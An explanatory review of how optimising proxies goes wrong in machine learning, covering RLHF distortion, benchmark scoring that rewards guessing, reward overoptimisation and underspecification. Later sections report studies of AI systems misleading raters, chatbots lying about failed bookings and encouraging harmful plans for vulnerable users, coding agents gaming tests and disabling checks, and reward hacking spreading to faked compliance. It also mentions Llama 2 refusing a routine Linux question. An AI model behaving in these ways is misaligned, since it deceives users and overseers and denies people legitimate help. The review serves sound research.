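Suppose that β is 5 and that a chatbot can explain a diagnosis in plain or technical language. Of every 100 users, 19 need the plain version, valuing it at 1 and the technical one at 0. The other 81 value the technical version at 0.1 and the plain one at 0. The 19 almost always pick the plain version, while the 81, whose preference is slight, pick the technical one only 62 per cent of the time. The plain version therefore wins 49.5 per cent of comparisons, so RLHF without a drift penalty will favour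 the technical one. Average utility is then 0.081, when the plain version would have given 0.19, a distortion of about 2.3.

This happens because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time. Someone with half as much at stake as the 19 would still pick the plain version 92 per cent of the time, so the comparisons barely register how much they need it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

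(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than decisive ones, because how often people waver shows how much they care. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 when β is 5.

### The exponential worst case and a reply

Limiting how far the chatbot may drift from the original model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose β is 10. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but three people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as A or B, and beats both almost every time. But B beats C slightly more often than A does, because of the few people who value B. Since people hardly ever compare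 A with B, the reward model scores B above A.

That would do no harm if the chatbot could give answer C, but the original model almost never gives it, and the limit on drift prevents training from making it common. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to give B, the higher-scoring of the two remaining answers. Average utility is 0.0003 when it could have been 0.1, a distortion of more than 300.

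The example works only if people compare answers that the model almost never gives, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without this mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. For RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the reward scores can be, the distortion is roughly proportional to β × B in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. Even a millionfold mismatch gives a B of only about 14. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

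The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that disagreement among users alone doesn't usually make RLHF fail. This is more reassuring for a developer that collects ratings of its own model's answers, as OpenAI did in 2022, than for one that reuses comparisons of other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback over RLHF. This method trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival within the drift limit, and it achieves the best possible guarantee however large the mismatch is.

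Both papers assume that people choose by the same probabilistic rule. Both also measure success by average utility, so distortion can be low even when results are very unequal. In the diagnosis example, the plain version is better on average but leaves 81 of every 100 users with nothing.

The problem extends to public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses all their votes to give each model a single score. Gölz and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the top-ranked model is about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

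### Why tests reward guessing

Scores on tests with known answers don't depend on users' tastes. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so a score works as a proxy even when no algorithm trains on it directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual scoring encourages hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence.

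Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used this kind of scoring, and the other gave only partial credit for answering "I don't know".

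OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of them correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

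The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to announce this in the question. The average score for answering is then:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 per cent confident then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60 per cent confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

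The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and adapted the safeguard to that rule, it improved every model's score at every error penalty they tried, including zero.

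### Objections to the incentive account

Scoring can't fully explain why models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the next word produces falsehoods even if the training text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) puts more weight on such causes, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring amplifies it. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These positions are compatible, since a model can always avoid falsehoods by answering fewer questions.

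It is also unclear how much scoring contributes to the problem. The *Nature* experiment tested new instructions on finished models and did not train any under different scoring rules. Reward models may also give higher scores to confident, detailed answers, in which case chatbots would keep presenting guesses as fact even if every benchmark changed.

Models may also be unable to follow a stated penalty. The four models in *Nature* abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored worse than the zero they would have earned by never answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found even less response in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But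 with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of increasing it.

Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The small models had apparently responded to the option to abstain and not to the stakes. Larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model weighs its confidence against the consequences of an error.

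Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of error would be for them. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for training a model to report accurate probabilities and applying each user's preferences about errors afterwards. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a hospital should act whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A hospital that weighs the errors differently can use the same predictions. Building the preferences into training can blur the distinction between high-risk and low-risk patients, and no later adjustment can restore it. Gans proves that keeping the two steps separate is at least as good for every decision, provided that building in the preferences makes extra information less valuable during training.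 Building them in can be better if people find probabilities too hard to use.

Moon tried a similar separation by estimating each model's chance of being right and applying the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored better than offering the model "I abstain" as an answer, as long as Moon had calibrated the estimates on the same kinds of question. Estimates calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse when used on another set at a threshold of 0.75.

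## Training experiments in which the true goal can be measured

To find when further training on a proxy starts to make a real model worse, researchers score the model's results on a second measure that they treat as the true goal and do not use in training.

In a small experiment reported in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. The average reward rose steadily, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 7 per cent. The model had learned to write until it reached the length limit, which usually cut off the line that should have contained its answer. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90 per cent before training to 11 per cent after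 it, and about two-thirds of the answers given in that form after training were correct. The trained model failed users who needed an answer, but the results don't show that it became worse at legal reasoning. A higher length limit might have prevented much of the fall in accuracy.

### The rise and fall of the true score

For a chatbot, the true goal is roughly what people want, and measuring that at many points during training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and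 used them as proxies.

They then maximised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF, an algorithm adjusts the language model itself. In both cases the gold score at first rose along with the proxy score and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

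best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model scores 0. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. α sets how much the gold score rises per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

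Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and falls back to 0 when d is 5. If β were 0.1, the peak would be twice as high and would come when d is 5. A larger reward model has roughly this effect. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score began to fall.

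Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for its effect. They tested only two sizes of language model. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

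Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Their results rule out the mildest case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, in which the proxy's errors are bell-shaped and independent of the goal, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

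The same pattern appears in some newer methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods using GPT-4's verdicts as the true goal. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall therefore seems better supported than either exact formula.

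### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor target

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, trace part of the problem to the way developers train reward models. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers in each comparison, so the reward model learns to classify which answer a person would pick. Reinforcement learning then treats the score as a quantity to increase and applies it to answers that nobody has compared. Lambert and Calandra use the term "objective mismatch" for this difference between how the score is learned and how it is used. The term comes from research on agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, where the most accurate predictor does not always produce the best behaviour.

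Reward models typically agree with raters on 60 to 75 per cent of new comparisons. Two reward models can both score 70 per cent but make different kinds of mistakes. One might make random mistakes when the answers are about equally good, while the other makes mistakes because it always favours the longer answer. A chatbot trained on the second will become long-winded, which can't be predicted from the score alone.

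According to Lambert and Calandra, developers tend to assume that a higher score from the reward model means a better chatbot, that the reward model captures whatever the final evaluations measure, and that training improves results on those evaluations. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. One of their examples is Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Presumably its training had rewarded refusals that sounded cautious.

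*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no new experiments. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence against its view. In their data, proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether that loss came from model size or from more data. However, all those proxies had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so the loss might predict this well among similar reward models but poorly across different kinds.

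### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the true reward can drop abruptly as well as gradually, so a developer who checks it regularly may still miss the chance to stop near the peak. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing and a video game. For each reward they compared neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

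In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. The true goal includes short journey times for everyone, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, so it never completed its journey. This raised the average speed because the cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, and they greatly outnumbered the cars trying to join.

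Observing the smaller networks would have given little warning, because their behavior was not a milder version of the larger networks' behavior. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem. Longer training and finer control over the agent's actions also reduced the true reward in some of the tests.

Greater ability sometimes improved results on the true goal. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true goal. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start. The researchers designed the nine rewards to be flawed in particular ways, so the five failures among them can't be used to estimate how often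 real rewards fail.

### Training a model on what convinces people

A reward model may give a high score to text that any person would reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated the more worrying possibility that RLHF also makes a model better at convincing people when it is wrong. They used tasks with known answers so that they could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

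In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They all earned more for correct judgements.

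| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | Wrong answers that people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still misjudged 46 per cent of them, up from 31 per cent. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

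Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the code that weaken this evidence against ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training under these conditions could make the model more persuasive but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model nearly always gave the same letter as its answer, whatever the question.

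They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could process them, and made some smaller changes. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not retest the task-specific reward model or repeat the study with people. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not correct this.

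Wen and colleagues' main measurement is still valid, since people did accept more wrong answers from those models. But the experiment no longer shows that a properly built RLHF system would have this effect. It supports only the narrower conclusion that training will favour whatever sounds right if neither the model nor its judge has the information to identify the right answer. Real raters are sometimes in that position, for example when they assess a long technical answer in a few minutes.

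### Training a model on its users' ratings

In ordinary RLHF, the model has little information about its raters, whereas a chatbot's users often tell it a great deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a company trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Carroll is also one of the critics of the previous experiment, and those critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

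Williams and colleagues further trained a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, using other language models to play the users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed personal problems and rewarded the chatbot for supporting harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage such plans after only a few rounds of training.

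Real users are unlikely to all reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a population in which only 2 per cent did and the other 98 per cent gave sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from the information it had about each user. It encouraged the harmful plans of the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result was much the same when the descriptions left this out.

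Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

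All the users were simulated, and their ratings depended on the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice or whether a company's safeguards would catch the problem. It does show that average ratings from a mostly sensible population don't protect the minority who reward harmful advice. The effect also appeared in another family of models, Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

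### Coding agents that pass the tests

These problems also occur in programming, even though a computer can run the code and check the result. Developers often train coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, by rewarding them for passing automated tests. Users want software that works, but a test checks only the cases its writer thought of. An agent may pass by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or by altering the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have started to encounter this behaviour as they rely more on reinforcement learning for coding.

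Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked how easily code that doesn't work could pass the tests. In a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems, 28.5 per cent had tests that accepted a solution Rajan had confirmed was wrong. In 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, the figure was 25 per cent. Across 134 sets of results that developers submitted to SWE-bench Verified, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people rated as equally difficult. This suggests that scores on the benchmark are too high, but doesn't prove that agents cheated, because weak tests also accept code with honest mistakes.

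Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the opportunity to cheat. According to Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026*, the evaluation group METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 0.7 per cent of its runs overall. On one task where o3 could see the scoring code, it gamed the scoring in every run. In one case it was supposed to write a faster program, but instead retrieved the answer the scorer had already calculated and disabled the check on running time.

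The coding-tool company Cursor more recently ran the same benchmark under a standard set-up and under a stricter one meant to keep agents from looking up known fixes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91 per cent of tasks under the standard set-up and 82 per cent under the strict one. Cursor found that the gap was much larger for newer, more advanced models than for older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same growth. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that this model had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks, which makes the comparison somewhat more credible. The gap measures how much a score depends on shortcuts, not the share of runs in which an agent took one.

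Models differ widely in how often they exploit the same shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby files. The lowest rate of exploitation was zero, so a capable agent doesn't have to take such shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72 per cent of the episodes, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. A reader of that reasoning could catch many of the exploits, but would need to recognise that the justification was wrong.

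One way to detect cheating is to run the code on extra tests that the agent has never seen. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared this with asking a language model to review what the agent had done. The reviewer was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added very little. The tests may still be useful where a reviewer can't tell a poor solution from a dishonest one.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), concludes that a habit of exploiting rewards can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. It reports that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts have gone on to conceal their intentions and fake compliance with their training, and that some of this behaviour survived later safety training. In their experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues also often saw harmful behaviour learned in one setting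 appear in others. They cite an earlier experiment in which Denison and colleagues designed a sequence of tasks to lead models from flattery to tampering with their own reward, but observed tampering only in very rare cases. Some spread therefore seems likely, but how much probably depends on the model and the training.

### Putting the user's own costs into training

In all these experiments, the reward left out or mismeasured something that mattered. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the training objective contains exactly what the user cares about and still produces a worse model.

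Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A common approach is to build this judgement into the loss, by multiplying the penalty by 99 whenever the patient has pneumonia. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the ordinary loss, −log p, so that it learns plain probabilities, and adjust them afterwards:

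adjusted probability of a condition = w × q / (sum of w × q over all conditions)

Here q is the probability the model gives to a condition and w is the condition's weight. If the only possibilities are pneumonia, with a weight of 99, and no pneumonia, with a weight of 1, a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia is adjusted to 50 per cent. The previous section described Gans's theoretical argument for separating prediction from preferences in this way. Autor and colleagues tested this approach experimentally.

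They used different kinds of neural network on two standard tasks, identifying diseases on chest X-rays and recognising objects in the CIFAR collections of small photographs. In most versions they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other, but in one X-ray version they weighted each condition by its rarity. They trained each model five times with the weights and five times without, then judged both sets by the weighted loss. In this table of averages, a lower loss is better, and a higher value means the final classifications were more useful given the weights.

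| Category with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Value, weighted training | Value, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
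| All X-ray conditions, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without weights and adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than training with weights in all seven comparisons, even though the weighted models were trained on that loss. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. The final classifications improved less, and sometimes not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same decision. Unweighted models did worse than weighted ones when they were not adjusted.

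Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two roles of the loss function. It governs choosing, which is how the model turns the information it has into a prediction, and learning, which is how much the model gains by extracting more information from the image. The weights are right for choosing, because the model should lean heavily towards predicting pneumonia if missing it is so much worse. But a model that leans this way gives nearly the same prediction for very different patients, so it gains less from learning to tell them apart.

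A two-category example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half the patients in a group of X-rays have pneumonia, and the model could learn to split them into one group with a 90 per cent chance of pneumonia and another with a 10 per cent chance. Learning this split would cut the ordinary loss by 53 per cent. With weights of 99 and 1, the model would predict pneumonia at 99 per cent for everyone before the split, and at 99.9 and 92 per cent for the two groups after it. The weighted loss would fall by only 31 per cent. Training follows the slope of the loss, so a flatter loss provides a weaker training signal. Multiplying the whole loss by a larger number wouldn't help, because in practice developers would compensate by taking smaller steps.

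The experiments support the result better than they support this explanation. Autor and colleagues point out that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, and pneumonia appears in only 0.3 per cent of the training images, so many of the relevant probabilities must be very low. The X-ray task also has many categories, and a heavy weight on one leaves little incentive to distinguish the others. That effect may matter more in this task. The weights were illustrative and did not come from doctors, and the study covers only classification. Within those limits, it gives reason to doubt that a training objective closer to the user's always produces a model that serves the user better.

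### What the second measure leaves out

In every experiment here, the measure that researchers treat as the true goal is itself a stand-in. Gao and colleagues used the output of another reward model. They acknowledge that their main limitation is the remaining gap between such labels and what people intend, since raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. Wen and colleagues, in their programming task, counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests, about 34 on average. That standard is stricter than the two tests used in training, but Rajan found that the same kind of standard accepted faulty code elsewhere.

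Whether an agent failed can depend on how researchers measure the true goal. In the COVID simulation, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for protecting health and the economy. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. A public health official might have called this policy a success, but the researchers counted it as a loss of true reward because their true goal also included limiting the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see any need for them.

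Comparing the proxy with a second measure will not reveal a fault that both share. If OpenAI's contractors tended to prefer long answers, the gold reward model probably learned to score them higher, and so did the proxies trained on its labels. A chatbot that became steadily more long-winded would then have improved on both measures.

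## Stress tests and the case for stable and robust models

A test can share a fault with training because both use data from the same place. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data, train a model on the rest and test it on the part they held back. This standard test shows how well the model handles new cases that resemble the old ones, but not how it will handle a hospital, a camera or a group of people missing from the data.

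Training rewards average accuracy on past data, but users need a model that works on their own future cases. Many models can be equally accurate on past data, but only some of them will keep working when conditions change. Since they all score the same, developers get one of the better ones only by luck. Developers should therefore require stability and robustness in addition to accuracy. A stable model behaves much the same whatever arbitrary choices its developers made in training, and a robust model keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change.

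*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a model that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the model can do well by looking at the background, but it fails on a cow at the beach. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model that uses shape and a model that uses colour will both score 100 per cent, and training could produce either. This is underspecification, in which many models score equally well in training and testing but behave differently in use.

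Now suppose the photographs are blurred, so that shape alone gives 90 per cent accuracy and colour gives 95. Training will favour colour, and every copy of the model will probably fail at the beach. Users suffer in both cases, but retraining the model and comparing the copies would expose only the underspecification, because the copies trained on blurred photographs would probably all fail in the same way.

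### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in models of the kind that companies and hospitals use. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.15 and D is 20, so both versions fit the early data equally well. However, the first predicts that about 6 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts about 30 per cent. The forecaster's starting guess for β and D determines which version the fitting produces.

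The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and varied only the random start of its final training on ImageNet. They stress-tested all the copies under new conditions. This table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

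| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. If those scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, most would lie between 15 and 24.5 per cent. A copy's standard score was almost no help in predicting its score on corrupted images, and copies that did well on one kind of corruption did not reliably do better on another.

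Copies of a model with the same average score also differed on individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. If such a model were making decisions about people, the outcome for some of them would depend on the seed.

But the average fall in accuracy matters more than the variation between copies. ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images, and even the best seed would have recovered only a few of them, so a perfectly stable version would have failed almost as badly. Training on far more images, as BiT did, helped much more than any choice of seed could. It didn't remove the variation, which was larger for BiT than for ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed reveals only part of the underspecification,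 because developers make many other arbitrary choices.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a model that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the eye. They trained 10 copies with different seeds and tested them on 3,712 standard images and 287 images from a type of camera not used in the training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. AUC varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies estimated risk about equally well for every familiar camera but differed markedly on the new one. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard test to choose between them. However,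 the study included only 10 copies, and the variation between them does not mean that they all performed badly.

The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy for particular skin types varied between copies by more than chance would explain, and found a sign of this for one type out of four (p = 0.03). With four tests, chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in nine. Their results for language models were clearer. Copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, were about equally accurate at judging how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

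Variation between seeds also makes it harder to establish that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images had a more than 5 per cent probability of falsely claiming superiority. That estimate left out variation between seeds. When the 2025 paper included it in simulations, claims of superiority required more evidence.

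### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the available data but is not what users want the model to detect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in a model they had trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH X-rays.

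The model achieved an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals together, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, where none of its training X-rays came from. It got the higher score largely by distinguishing between the two hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, and another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately.

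Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by choosing training samples in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The model then did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When they instead made pneumonia much more common in the samples from one hospital, the model's score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

The shortcut may have inflated the score more than it damaged the model. In Indiana, the combined model had an AUC of 0.815, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the models trained on a single hospital. These figures are imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, a hospital that bought the combined model because of its score of 0.931 would have gotten worse performance than it expected.

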